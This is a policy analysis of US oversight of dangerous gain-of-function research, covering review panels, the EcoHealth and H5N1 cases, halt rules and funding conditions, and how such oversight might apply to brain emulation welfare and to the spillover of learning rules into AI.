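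For Category 2, the agency referred the project to its department, whose reviewers could not report directly to the head of the office that might fund the work. They needed wider expertise, including in public health preparedness and the development of vaccines and drugs. Their department could also invite non-voting members from elsewhere in government. The review had to establish seven things:

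- Independent reviewers had found the science sound and worthwhile.
- The potential benefits to society justified the potential risks.
- No feasible alternative could answer the same question equally well with less risk.
- The investigator and institution could do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
- The researchers would communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allowed the government or institution to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
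- The research was ethically justifiable.

The department's reviewers only made a recommendation, and the funding agency still had to approve the project. The policy reserved final decisions for an official of at least Assistant Secretary rank, or one legally responsible for awarding the money. Either could delegate the decision to an official of at least Deputy Assistant Secretary rank. The second option could have kept the decision inside the funding agency, which often has that legal responsibility. The National Science Foundation, which also funds neuroscience, has no parent department, so it would have carried out both levels of review itself.

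### A single panel and a prohibited class

In 2024, reviewers could accept a dangerous project if its benefits justified the danger. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, the ITPRB's main task is to make sure a potential DGOF project falls outside the prohibited class. Benefits still count, because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against its possible harm. The 2026 policy does not repeat the seven criteria and leaves the panel to write its own.

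The panel must include officials and specialists in:

- molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine
- biosafety, biosecurity, biodefence and cybersecurity
- medical countermeasures for people and animals
- law enforcement and national security
- ethics and public health policy
- preparedness for public health and agricultural emergencies
- the rules on select agents

It may add other fields, and would have to do so before reviewing emulation, because the list doesn't include neuroscience, animal welfare or AI.

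The head of a department or agency can ask the panel to report within 30 days instead of the usual 90 if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The new rule still requires a review, whereas the 2024 policy let a department's secretary exempt all research on a particular agent from review for 180 days at a time during an emergency.

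The panel will see more than the projects that agencies consider risky, because agencies must also send it investigators' attestations, including negative ones. It may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative ones each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none. The panel's independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up together, and the policy doesn't explain what happens if an agency rejects its advice.

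### Four referrals since 2017

Only the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a record of reviewing enhanced pathogen projects at this level, under its 2017 rules. GAO counted three referrals by September 2022, all from the NIH institute that funds most of this research. The HHS page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* now lists four.

Two of the projects were influenza studies that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the 2014 pause had interrupted. NIH referred them for review in 2018. The reviewers found no equally effective method that was less risky, and they accepted both projects with changes. NIH released the money in 2019.

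HHS and GAO give different accounts of the next project, which NIH referred in 2019. According to HHS, the reviewers found the enhanced pathogen work unacceptable as proposed, and the institute funded only the rest. GAO reported that the reviewers found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. In both accounts the enhanced pathogen work did not go ahead, but they differ on whether the department or the funder was stricter. With so few cases, this disagreement makes it hard to tell how much the extra review added.

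The fourth project, referred in 2024, was mainly enhanced pathogen work. The reviewers found that work unacceptable, and the institute funded none of the project. According to the department, its reviewers rejected the risky work in half the projects they saw.

Four referrals is few compared with the 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH supported with the agents covered by the older DURC policies, according to officials cited in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). But a referral rate can't be calculated from these figures, because most work with a listed agent does not enhance it, and the same project can be counted in several years.

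The low number may also reflect screening and changes to proposals before referral. A programme officer at the NIH institute first looked for projects that might need department review, and a committee then assessed them. Researchers whose work qualified could accept the review, change or remove the part that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Many would presumably rather change an experiment than wait for a department's decision. The possibility of review may therefore have made some research safer without a referral, but it may also have ended some useful experiments.

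### What the department did not publish

In 2023 GAO assessed the department's system against five elements of effective oversight: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It found shortcomings in the first two. The department could review only what funding agencies sent it, and GAO could not judge the reviewers' expertise because the department did not disclose enough about them. The group's chair said confidentiality protected members, and officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO thought the department could still publish the reviewers' qualifications without naming them.

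The department did not explain publicly how it applied its criteria either. Officials said they wanted to protect researchers' intellectual property and keep discussions candid. By December 2025 the department had not carried out GAO's recommendations to publish more about its reviewers and methods.

GAO's 2026 report covers a wider range of pathogen research. The department's agencies tell the White House how many DURC projects they support, what the risks are and which safeguards apply, but they do not publish this information. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said nothing required them to, while officials at two other agencies supported publishing general figures. The auditors reviewed the agencies' written procedures but did not check whether staff followed them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the low number of referrals reflects careful or careless screening.

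The 2026 policy requires the ITPRB to publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would answer part of this criticism. It also requires the panel to provide its members' names, but does not specify whether they will be public.

### Missed risks and abandoned research

Critics argue that the people who decide on referrals want the research to go ahead. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes internal emails that the advocacy group obtained through a freedom of information request. One committee member reasoned that a coronavirus proposal probably needed no extra scrutiny because it used so little genetic material from a restricted virus. The group campaigns on the issue, and one member's remark does not explain the whole decision. But the emails show how a reviewer can use a plausible technical argument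 to keep a project from closer review. Under the 2017 rules, the department would never have seen such a project.

Scientists who defend the research worry about delay and lost knowledge. The two influenza projects waited more than four years after the pause for their funds to be released, though the researchers could use the money for other work in the meantime. Of eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose half of the experts to balance those who stressed the benefits against those who stressed the risks, so the split is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that some of the knowledge could not come from any other method.

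Nobody knows how many dangerous projects escaped referral or how many good ones researchers abandoned to avoid it, though these cases matter most to the two sides' arguments. Audits under the 2026 policy could produce evidence about the first number, but nothing in the policy would measure the second.

### Applying the seven criteria to emulation

The seven criteria do not mention viruses, so reviewers could apply them to emulation with little change. The first is scientific merit, which ordinary peer review could judge. Merit also matters for welfare, because a badly designed experiment on an emulation that can feel would cause harm without producing any knowledge.

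Weighing benefits against risks is harder. With pathogens, reviewers compare lives that research might save with lives that an accident might take. An emulation panel would have to compare a better painkiller for humans with pain that a simulated mouse may not feel. Reviewers may also disagree about whether spillover into AI is a benefit or a risk. A proposal might list a new learning rule as a benefit because it could improve AI, which is the outcome that worries critics. The panel would first have to decide whether faster progress in AI counts for or against a project.

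The requirement that no equally effective, less risky method exists would probably do the most to protect emulations. Many projects have safer versions. Researchers studying vision could leave out the pain pathways, and those fitting a model to data could run it in short bursts and stop when its activity resembled distress. Someone testing whether a model walks correctly needs only one copy. A panel could require these changes without deciding whether the model can feel, because they would add little burden even if it can't.

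The test is weakest for the experiments that cause the most concern. A painkiller study, for example, would be pointless with the pain pathways removed. The result also depends on how researchers word their question. Only an emulation can show how an emulated mouse responds to injury, but researchers could find out which of two drugs relieves pain better by using living mice, or human volunteers if the pain is mild. Reviewers should therefore consider the broader question behind the research. Otherwise, investigators could always pass the test by describing their own method as the question.

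The panel must also decide whether an emulation is less risky than living animals, which is difficult. Living mice certainly feel pain and an emulation may not, but researchers can run an emulation far more often. Suppose a study would use either 40 living mice or 4,000 runs of an emulated mouse, and each run would hurt as much as the procedure hurts a living mouse, if the emulation feels pain. A reviewer who gives the emulation a 1 per cent chance of feeling pain would expect the same amount of suffering from both. At 5 per cent the emulation is five times worse, and at 0.1 per cent it is ten times better. No evidence can show which figure is right, but the panel could cap the number of runs so that the emulation remained the better choice even by its more cautious members' estimates.

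The test would do less about spillover. Steven Byrnes would rather researchers mapped the hypothalamus before the cortex, but mapping the hypothalamus isn't a safer way to answer questions about the cortex. A panel applying the test could ask researchers to study a circuit with fixed connections instead of searching for its learning rule, but only if that would answer their question.

The fourth criterion covers the investigator and the institution. The health department told GAO that it looks at an institution's past safety record, but no laboratory has a record with emulations that might suffer. Reviewers could instead ask whether the team has secure computers, someone to watch the model's activity, and the authority to stop a run at any hour. Pausing an emulation is much easier than containing a virus, but a stolen copy would be as hard to recover as an escaped virus.

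The fifth criterion, responsible communication, would cover the model file as well as the paper. Private projects would have difficulty meeting the criterion on funding. HHS noted that NIH had funded the two influenza projects through awards that allowed special conditions. A philanthropist who makes an unrestricted gift cannot impose such conditions later.

In pathogen policy, the ethical criterion comes last and covers a broad set of values, including avoiding harm, justice and respect for persons. For welfare risk, this criterion would be the main question. Respect for persons would apply directly to an emulation of a human being, which might be a person and might object to what researchers were doing. Functionalists and followers of Searle would disagree about this criterion more than any other, so a panel should settle the factual criteria first. The panel may find that a safer design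 makes the disagreement irrelevant.

The health department's 2017 rules had an eighth criterion, which the 2024 policy left out. Reviewers had to judge that the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, so that researchers would not create a danger nature was unlikely to produce. An emulation panel could use a similar rule and allow researchers to reproduce only the kinds of pain and illness that real patients or animals suffer. This would permit a model of chronic pain but rule out inventing new forms of distress.

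### Which emulation projects should go up, and to whom

A university's animal committee would send up cases that depend on whether a model can feel. It should also send a project to a higher panel if:

- researchers planned to activate pain or fear circuits in an emulated mammal for a long total running time
- the project set out to find a general learning rule, or would give one to an AI developer
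- anyone planned to run an emulation of a large part of a human brain

Under the 2024 arrangement, a federally funded project would go to the department its funder belonged to, so the National Science Foundation's projects would get less independent review than NIH's. The 2026 model of one panel for all funders is fairer. The shared outside committee that would review difficult cases for universities could serve as that panel.

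The panel could publish most of its welfare decisions in full, since knowing why reviewers rejected an experiment on an emulated mouse would not help anyone do harm. Spillover decisions need more care. If the panel announced that it had restricted a project for containing a valuable learning rule, AI companies would know where to look. In these cases, the panel might be able to safely release only annual totals and general reasons.

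A foundation that pays for emulation research would have no department above it to which it could pass high-risk projects. It could make review by the shared panel a condition of its grants, and several foundations could fund the panel together so that none of them chose the reviewers. Otherwise, a foundation that exists to promote emulation would judge research it wanted done, which is what critics object to in NIH's case.

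A company that pays for its own research is both investigator and funder, so it would have nobody to refer a project to. Eon Systems could ask an outside panel to review its next virtual animal, but it would have little reason to accept an unwelcome answer. The ITPRB is not a precedent, because it reviews only projects that a federal agency is considering funding. For a company, outside review would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

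### Whether to prohibit anything

A ban has advantages over review. Investigators know in advance that they won't get the money, so they have no reason to argue that their project is the exception, and reviewers don't have to refuse colleagues one by one. A ban can also take effect before the danger exists. The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Wain-Hobson calls this ban excellent and in line with the views of many scientists who had signed a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*.

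But a ban prevents any good the research would have done, and it needs a clear boundary, which the DGOF class lacks. The older review system also refused projects, as the 2019 and 2024 cases suggest, so a ban is not the only way to stop dangerous work. A ban makes most sense where the harm would be severe, the lost benefits small, and the prohibited act easy to recognise from the facts.

Metzinger's moratorium would in effect prohibit any emulation that might be conscious, including those that could spare living animals. A narrower prohibition is easier to defend. A funder could refuse to support projects that run an emulation of a particular person without that person's consent, or that cause an emulated mammal severe distress for no scientific purpose. Someone who thinks emulations cannot feel would lose almost nothing under either rule.

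Painkiller research does not belong in the prohibited class, even though it might cause real suffering. Its possible benefits are large, and a panel could set limits like those animal committees already apply when they approve painful studies on living mice. The panel should also be able to refuse a particular study, as the health department did with pathogens.

A prohibited class is much harder to justify for spillover. A ban on seeking the cortex's learning rule would stop much ordinary neuroscience that may help patients, while companies using their own money kept looking for it. The harm from any one project is also probably tiny. A ban on giving AI developers a finished rule would hinder science less, but review would be enough until somebody has such a rule.

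## Conditions, halts and publication once work has begun

Reviewers approve a project based on a forecast of its risks, which may turn out to be wrong. American pathogen policy therefore requires researchers, throughout the project, to follow a risk mitigation plan, submit to regular checks, and stop if the work becomes more dangerous than expected.

### The plan and the duty to stop

Under the U.S. government's 2024 guidance, a plan had to list the risks that the IRE had found and explain how the institution would deal with them. Many of the measures the guidance offered committees were ones laboratories already took, such as safety training and health checks for staff. Others were additions, such as changing the experiment's design or confirming beforehand that existing drugs and vaccines worked against the agent. The institution also had to manage the agent from its creation, through any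 transfers, to its destruction. If these measures were not enough, the funder could consider asking the researchers to leave details out of their papers or refusing to fund the work.

The U.S. government's 2024 policy required progress reports once a year for Category 1 projects and twice a year for Category 2. The IRE had to review each plan at least once a year. An investigator who realised midway that a project might belong in either category had to halt it, tell the funder and the institution, and wait for approval of a new assessment and plan. The policy set no deadline for notifying the funder or institution.

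The U.S. Government's 2026 policy keeps the annual review. It does not mention separate progress reports, though NIH grants require yearly ones anyway. Its duty to halt depends on what has changed:

- If an unreviewed project starts to look like potential DGOF research, the investigator stops, analyses the risks with the IRE and informs the funder.
- If the risk rises in a project that the ITPRB has already reviewed, the investigator stops and tells the IRE, the institution's contact officer and the funder, so that they can decide whether the plan needs changing.
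- If any project may have become DGOF research, the investigator stops immediately and tells all three within 24 hours.

The 2026 plan is meant to prevent DGOF research, so a result in the last group means the plan has failed, and no revised plan could make the work eligible for federal money.

It is unclear what event triggers the 24-hour deadline, because the definition of DGOF depends on an unexplained "substantial risk". A funder could solve this by writing a numerical threshold into the grant. The 2024 guidance allowed for this, since department reviewers could set a threshold in advance and meet again if a project crossed it. NIH had already tried something similar with EcoHealth Alliance.

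### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from animals to people. NIH gave it a grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work. In May 2016, NIAID, the NIH institute in charge of the grant, asked whether some planned work with engineered coronaviruses fell under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if any of them grew much faster than expected.

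NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of the grant. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) gives the condition's history. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as much as the strain it was based on, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The condition was good in most respects because it specified a measurable limit, a baseline and who should receive the data.

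But NIAID accidentally left the condition out when it renewed the grant in 2017, and restored a weaker version in 2018. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID "immediately" but no longer had to stop, and the baseline became "wild type strains", meaning viruses as they occur in nature.

EcoHealth's report on the year to May 2019 was due that September but arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment that, according to NIH, appeared to have passed the limit. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had already reported the same experiment in April 2018. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments, and asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, but NIH never received them. EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a federally required clause giving EcoHealth access to the institute's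 records.

EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH's logs showed that EcoHealth had never been locked out and had used the system on 72 days while the report was outstanding. NIH does not believe that either experiment was connected to the virus that caused COVID-19.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticises both sides. NIH should have asked about the missing report within 30 days but took almost two years. The auditors agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had told EcoHealth how, or how soon, to notify it. They did not assess the science, so their audit cannot settle whether the virus passed the limit. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president,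 Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years (House Oversight Committee, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, 2025).

NIAID's omission in 2017 makes the dispute harder to judge. If EcoHealth was right about the date, the experiment happened in a year when EcoHealth's award notice did not contain the condition, although HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout. The 2026 policy's 24-hour deadline would have prevented the argument about what "immediately" meant, but it would not have produced the notebooks. The 2024 policy dealt with that problem more directly, by making the main grantee responsible for its partners' compliance and suggesting that the grantee write the requirements into their contracts.

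### The H5N1 papers

Stopping an experiment does not prevent the spread of what researchers have already learned from it. The two H5N1 studies that led to the 2012 policy raised this problem. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a flu virus, derived at least partly from H5N1, that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

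In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for such omissions before. The recommendation depended on having a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but none existed. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in many countries and keep the details from spreading further. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

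The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, and both had appeared by the end of June. The board now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce this result.

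The board may have changed its mind because the evidence had improved, or because redaction had turned out to be impractical. Either way, it considered the question too late, after the teams had finished the experiments and other scientists had heard about them. The U.S. government's 2024 guidance tried to avoid a repeat by telling researchers to plan from the proposal stage how they would communicate results. They could publish in full, add context, withhold details, share the results only with selected people, wait for an agreed event that lowered the risk, or publish nothing. The U.S. government's 2026 policy lists notifying journals before submission as a possible safeguard, but only encourages journals to set up their own reviews.

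### When to halt an emulation

A halt rule for emulation could copy the best feature of the EcoHealth condition, a limit that anyone can measure. Animal research uses similar limits, called humane endpoints. When an animal shows a specified sign, such as a certain loss of weight, experimenters must end its part in the study. For an emulated mouse, a committee might require a halt if activity in the circuits that register injury rose above the level recorded in living mice during a mild procedure and stayed above it for more than a few seconds of simulated time. The software could detect this and stop the run, so the rule would not depend on a researcher's willingness to report a bad result.

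The baseline should come from living animals. If it came from the emulation's own normal activity, a model whose pain circuits were always overactive would never trigger a halt. Even a good baseline will not help with a faulty model whose activity is unlike anything in a living brain, so the committee would need a second trigger, such as runaway firing across most of the model. Such firing may be harmless, since people usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole brain, but stopping the run would waste only a little computing time.

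Many of the runs needed to fit a model would probably trigger the alarm. If each alarm needed a committee decision, researchers would soon ask for a looser limit or find ways around the software. A better rule would have two levels. The software would end a run at the first alarm and record it, and the researchers would give the number of alarms in their progress report. If the same alarm kept returning after they had adjusted the model, they would have to halt the project and tell the committee within 24 hours.

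Annual reports would be too infrequent for a fast emulation. A model running at 100 times normal speed would simulate a century between yearly reviews, and a laboratory might be running many copies. Reports should therefore be due after a set amount of simulated time, totalled across all copies. The software should also send its logs to the committee automatically, so that nobody has to ask the laboratory for them years later. Any partner should accept the same terms in writing before receiving the model.

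With a human emulation, the most obvious trigger for a halt would be the emulated person asking to stop. The person would need a reliable way to ask, and the researchers should not be able to overrule the request.

If researchers found that a learning rule from their model also trained ordinary AI networks well, switching off the emulation would not contain the spillover. They would have to stop sharing the result until reviewers had considered it. A 24-hour reporting deadline would help, because it could alert reviewers before the researchers described the rule at a conference, as Fouchier did with his results.

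### Pausing, storing and deleting

When researchers halt a run, pausing the emulation is the least troubling choice. A paused emulation has no experiences, and it will not notice the gap if it resumes from exactly the same state. The software should stop every part at once, because shutting down the senses before the rest of the brain could cause the deprivation that the halt was meant to prevent. An emulation paused in distress will still be in distress when it resumes, so the researchers need to find and correct the cause first. A long pause could also harm a human emulation, whose family and friends would grow older in the meantime.

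Storing an emulation pauses it with no planned end, which lets people put things right if they later learn that it could feel. Storage also takes little disk space. At four bytes each, the strengths of the 26 billion connections in the simulated mouse cortex would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But someone could steal a stored emulation, or a later owner might run it without safeguards. A copy saved during severe distress is especially dangerous to keep, because anyone who resumed it would restart the distress. Storage also does the emulation no good if nobody ever runs it again.

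Deleting an emulation removes these dangers, but deleting the last copy ends any chance of further life, which is closer to killing. Deletion matters much less if a recent backup survives. Laboratories routinely kill mice painlessly at the end of a study, and animal committees accept this, so researchers could delete an emulated mouse if the same rules applied to it. Someone who thinks that death harms a mouse by taking away its future might object more strongly to deleting an emulated one, because giving it a pleasant life would take few resources. But the same reasoning seems to require people to create as many contented mice as their computers can hold, which few would accept. By contrast, deleting the last copy of a human emulation without the person's consent would be very hard to defend if the emulation could be conscious.

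Deleting a halted emulation is the best protection against theft and spillover, but storing it may be kinder, and the laboratory needs evidence of what went wrong. Pathogen policy doesn't face this conflict. The U.S. government's 2024 policy told institutions to destroy agents they no longer needed, and destroying a virus wrongs nobody. For an emulation, the laboratory could encrypt a copy and give the key to the committee, which would decide by a fixed date whether the researchers should repair, store or delete it. Repairing or deleting an animal emulation would usually be better than storing it indefinitely. A human emulation should be stored by default, unless the person had chosen otherwise.

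Researchers could also restore a copy saved before the distress began. This emulation would not remember the distress, which is better for it than resuming in distress. But the distress would still have happened, and the project's records should include it.

### Pain relief during a run

Anders Sandberg suggests in his 2014 paper that researchers could give emulated animals simulated pain relief. Painkillers for living animals wear off, have side effects and may not reach the right cells. In an emulation, a programmer could block the signals of the neurons that carry pain. This would be equivalent to the anaesthetic that animal committees expect for surgery, and researchers could use it in any study that was not about pain.

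Blocking an emulated mouse's pain signals would not stop everything unpleasant, because the mouse could still be hungry or afraid. Blocking the signals from a simulated body would also miss pain that begins in the brain, as it does in some people after a stroke. Researchers could test the method by silencing the same neurons in living mice and checking whether the animals stopped protecting an injury. That test would involve some pain, and its result would apply to the emulation only if the emulation was accurate.

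Pain relief can also spoil an experiment, because blocking some neurons changes the behaviour of others. Researchers testing whether a model matches its animal might therefore need to leave the pain system working. They could use milder safeguards, such as giving the model a body and access to food, and running it briefly at low speed while someone watched. A painkiller study could limit the length of each run and block pain signals as soon as the measurement was complete.

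### Maps, code and parameters

Withholding a file can protect an emulation from people who would mistreat it, or keep a useful method from AI developers. The suggestions in this table are examples.

| Material | What others could do with it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome or brain recordings | Study the brain; build their own models | Publish |
| Model code | Check the work; run other models | Publish, unless it contains a new learning rule |
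| Fitted parameters (the values that make the model behave like the animal) | Run the emulation, given the map and the code | Approved users only, if the model covers most of a sentient animal's brain |
| Saved state of a run | Resume one particular emulation | Do not release |
| Learning rule | Train other AI systems | Review before disclosure |

The case for publishing connectomes is strong. Shiu and colleagues could build their fly model because other researchers had published the wiring. If each laboratory kept its maps to itself, others would have to scan more brains, which means killing more animals. Outsiders also need the data to check claims such as Eon Systems' "upload". AI developers would gain little from a map alone.

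Restricting fitted parameters would be better, because without them a detailed model may not behave like the animal at all. This would follow the 2024 guidance's option of publishing most of a result while restricting access to the dangerous part. But it would not work for simple models. Shiu and colleagues took their signal strengths directly from the wiring, so anyone with the public map can rebuild their model. If models this simple turned out to be enough for sentience, publishing the map would be almost the same as publishing the emulation.

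Restricted access needs someone to run it, and the H5N1 board had nobody to do it. Emulation researchers could set up a committee for this before they have anything to restrict. NIH already shares much human genetic data through a committee that checks who wants the data and why. An emulation committee could require users to keep the halt software running and not to pass on the emulation file. It should approve critics as readily as colleagues, since outsiders might notice signs of distress that the modellers had missed.

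Delay is most useful when it has a clear endpoint. A laboratory could hold back a whole-brain mouse model until independent reviewers had run it briefly and looked for signs of distress. A learning rule has no such endpoint, because nobody can say when AI will be safe enough for the rule to be released. A fixed delay of a year would at least give safety researchers time to study the rule first. But it would achieve little if another laboratory was about to publish the same discovery. That can happen, as when the two H5N1 teams, working separately, submitted their papers within months of each other.

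## Who is bound by the rules

The 2024 and 2026 policies attach conditions to federal money but don't make any experiment illegal. A laboratory must accept the rules to get a grant and may lose the grant if it breaks them. The government didn't need a new law to introduce these conditions. But the conditions have little effect on people who don't need the money, and some of the most ambitious emulation work takes place at private companies.

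### Conditions attached to grants

The U.S. government's 2024 policy directed agencies to make compliance a condition of funding, for instance through the terms of each award. The government's 2026 policy requires all funding agencies to do this. The 2026 policy covers investigators who receive or apply for federal life sciences funding, institutions that receive it, and the agencies themselves.

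A funding condition can reach beyond the project the grant pays for. NIH's guidelines on genetically engineered material are a term of its awards, but they apply throughout the institutions it supports. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a broader biosafety policy that would work the same way and also cover naturally occurring pathogens. NIH is so large a funder that few American universities could afford to refuse its terms.

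Some laws also apply to pathogen laboratories regardless of who funds them. For example, anyone who holds a select agent must register with federal regulators, and both policies leave that requirement in place. Brain emulation has no equivalent requirement, because nobody needs permission to hold a connectome or run a brain model.

A system built on grant terms also depends on the general rules for federal grants, which the White House budget office has proposed to overhaul. The biologists' society AIBS notes in its *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) that Congress blocked the overhaul only until 11 December 2026. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that some agencies have already adopted some of its provisions, including political review of awards and wider powers to end projects. Wider powers could make safety conditions easier to enforce, but they could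 also discourage researchers from filing safety reports if they fear an agency would use one as an excuse to end their grant.

### Private money inside and outside universities

A university laboratory can use federal money for one experiment and a donor's money for the next. Both policies try, in different ways, to stop researchers from avoiding review by switching funding sources.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
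|---|---|---|
| Federally funded project | Review by the agency or its department | No money for DGOF research; outside review for potential DGOF research |
| Privately funded project at a federally funded institution | Institution attests that it applies the policy's oversight, where the agency has authority to ask | Institution checks the project and reports it once a year if it is DGOF or potential DGOF research |
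| Project at a body with no federal life sciences money | "Strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight | "Strongly encouraged", with a warning about future funding |

In 2024, oversight of privately funded research depended mainly on whether an agency had the legal authority to ask about it. If the agency did, the institution's committee was supposed to weigh a project's risks and benefits before it began and carry out a mitigation plan. The institution would report only the number of these studies each year.

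The 2026 policy requires institutions to check all their life sciences research against its definitions. But the ITPRB does not review privately funded projects, and the ban on federal funding does not stop them. The policy encourages institutions to assess the risks and make plans to prevent DGOF research, but requires neither. Another passage requires institutions to have policies for "addressing" such research whatever its funding, without specifying what that involves. If this requirement is read narrowly, a university could host a privately funded DGOF project, report it every year and still comply.

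The 2026 policy warns organizations that receive no federal money that ignoring its advice may affect their later eligibility for grants and contracts. That matters to a start-up that hopes to sell to the government, but not to one with wealthy investors and no such plans. A footnote says that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require "additional statutory action", and leaves a working group to explore rules for private research. In August 2026 the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for an independent regulator with broad authority over dangerous pathogen research. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* reports her view that without such a regulator another laboratory leak is likely, especially where research is privately financed or takes place abroad.

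### Penalties and audits

Under the 2024 policy, an agency could suspend, limit or end an institution's funding and refuse it future grants, but the policy did not specify for how long. The 2026 policy allows immediate loss of current funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences money. Agencies may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so a whole university could in principle lose its grants because of one person. An agency would probably hesitate to do that to a major research university over a single omission, and it can choose a milder penalty because the policy sets only a maximum.

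Recipients could also be liable for fraud under the 2026 policy. Agencies must write a clause into every life sciences award in which the recipient confirms that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knew that an attestation was false would therefore have a financial reason to report it.

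This threat is weaker than it looks. The act requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the truth, so an investigator who sincerely misjudged an experiment would not be liable. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. Courts consider, among other things, whether the government refuses to pay when recipients break the rule. If agencies keep funding institutions they know are breaking the 2026 policy, the clause will be hard to use in court.

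Audits could catch honest mistakes as well as lies, but even if the ITPRB used its full power to check 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, it would miss three out of four wrong answers. At 5 per cent, it would miss 19 out of 20. A small risk of being caught may still deter a dishonest researcher when the penalty is large, but it does not make an honest one more accurate. Emulation is such a small field that a panel could check every declaration. A foundation that imposed similar conditions would have to enforce them through its grant contracts, because the False Claims Act protects only government money.

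### Why emulation falls outside both policies

Both policies apply only to pathogens, toxins and similar biological agents, so they don't cover a slice of mouse brain or a computer file, however much harm someone might do with the file.

A second barrier is that the 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that came out of such work. This is sensible for pathogens, because a virus that exists only on a computer cannot infect anyone. With emulation, however, the harm to the animal would happen inside the computer, so a rule that applied only to physical products would never cover it. The 2024 policy had only voluntary guidance on computation, for models that could directly help someone design an enhanced pathogen or a new agent.

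The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to extend their oversight to "research in which other fields converge with biology". A university could have cited that passage to let its IRE review a brain emulation, although nothing required it to. The 2026 policy has no such passage. It directs OSTP to convene a group to monitor developments where biology meets AI, including computational life sciences research. Emulation fits that description, but the group has no stated power over projects. OSTP must also review the policy at least every four years and consider risks from new technology, so by July 2030 it could revisit whether the policy should cover emulation.

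The 2026 policy could stop an emulation project today for reasons unrelated to welfare or spillover. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", a label that the 2025 executive order applied to China, among others. An American team therefore could not use federal money to have a Chinese laboratory image a mouse brain. The exemption for computational work also excludes projects that involve such countries or institutions, so a federally funded collaboration with the Beijing group that built the 2024 worm model could be ineligible too.

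Animal welfare law has a similar gap. The Animal Welfare Act covers many private laboratories but excludes mice and rats bred for research. Rules attached to federal health funding protect those animals, but a company that scanned mouse brains with its own money could fall outside both the act and those rules. Under Sandberg's rule, its emulated mice would then fall outside them too.

### Who pays for emulation research

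NIH does not report spending on brain emulation separately, so any estimate of the federal share has to start from individual projects. Its BRAIN Initiative, which supports new ways of studying the brain, helped pay for the adult fly connectome. In 2023 the initiative announced 11 grants, worth $150 million over five years, to develop methods for mapping a whole mouse brain. IARPA, an intelligence research agency, was the main funder of the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex.

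Wellcome has supported fly connectomics at Cambridge. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, runs the Janelia campus, which has mapped large parts of the fly's nervous system and worked with Google on the zebrafish recordings. Companies such as Eon Systems and Flourish rely on investors. Public money pays for much of the remaining work, in Germany, Japan and China.

A condition on federal funding would probably reach four or five of the nine recent projects already discussed. Federal money supported the adult fly map, the worm signalling atlas, MICrONS and the fly feeding model. The mouse cortex simulation is a partial case, because the Allen Institute holds NIH grants but its Japanese partners supplied the supercomputer. The condition would probably miss the zebrafish benchmark, the Beijing worm model, Eon's virtual fly and Flourish's search for the brain's core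 algorithm.

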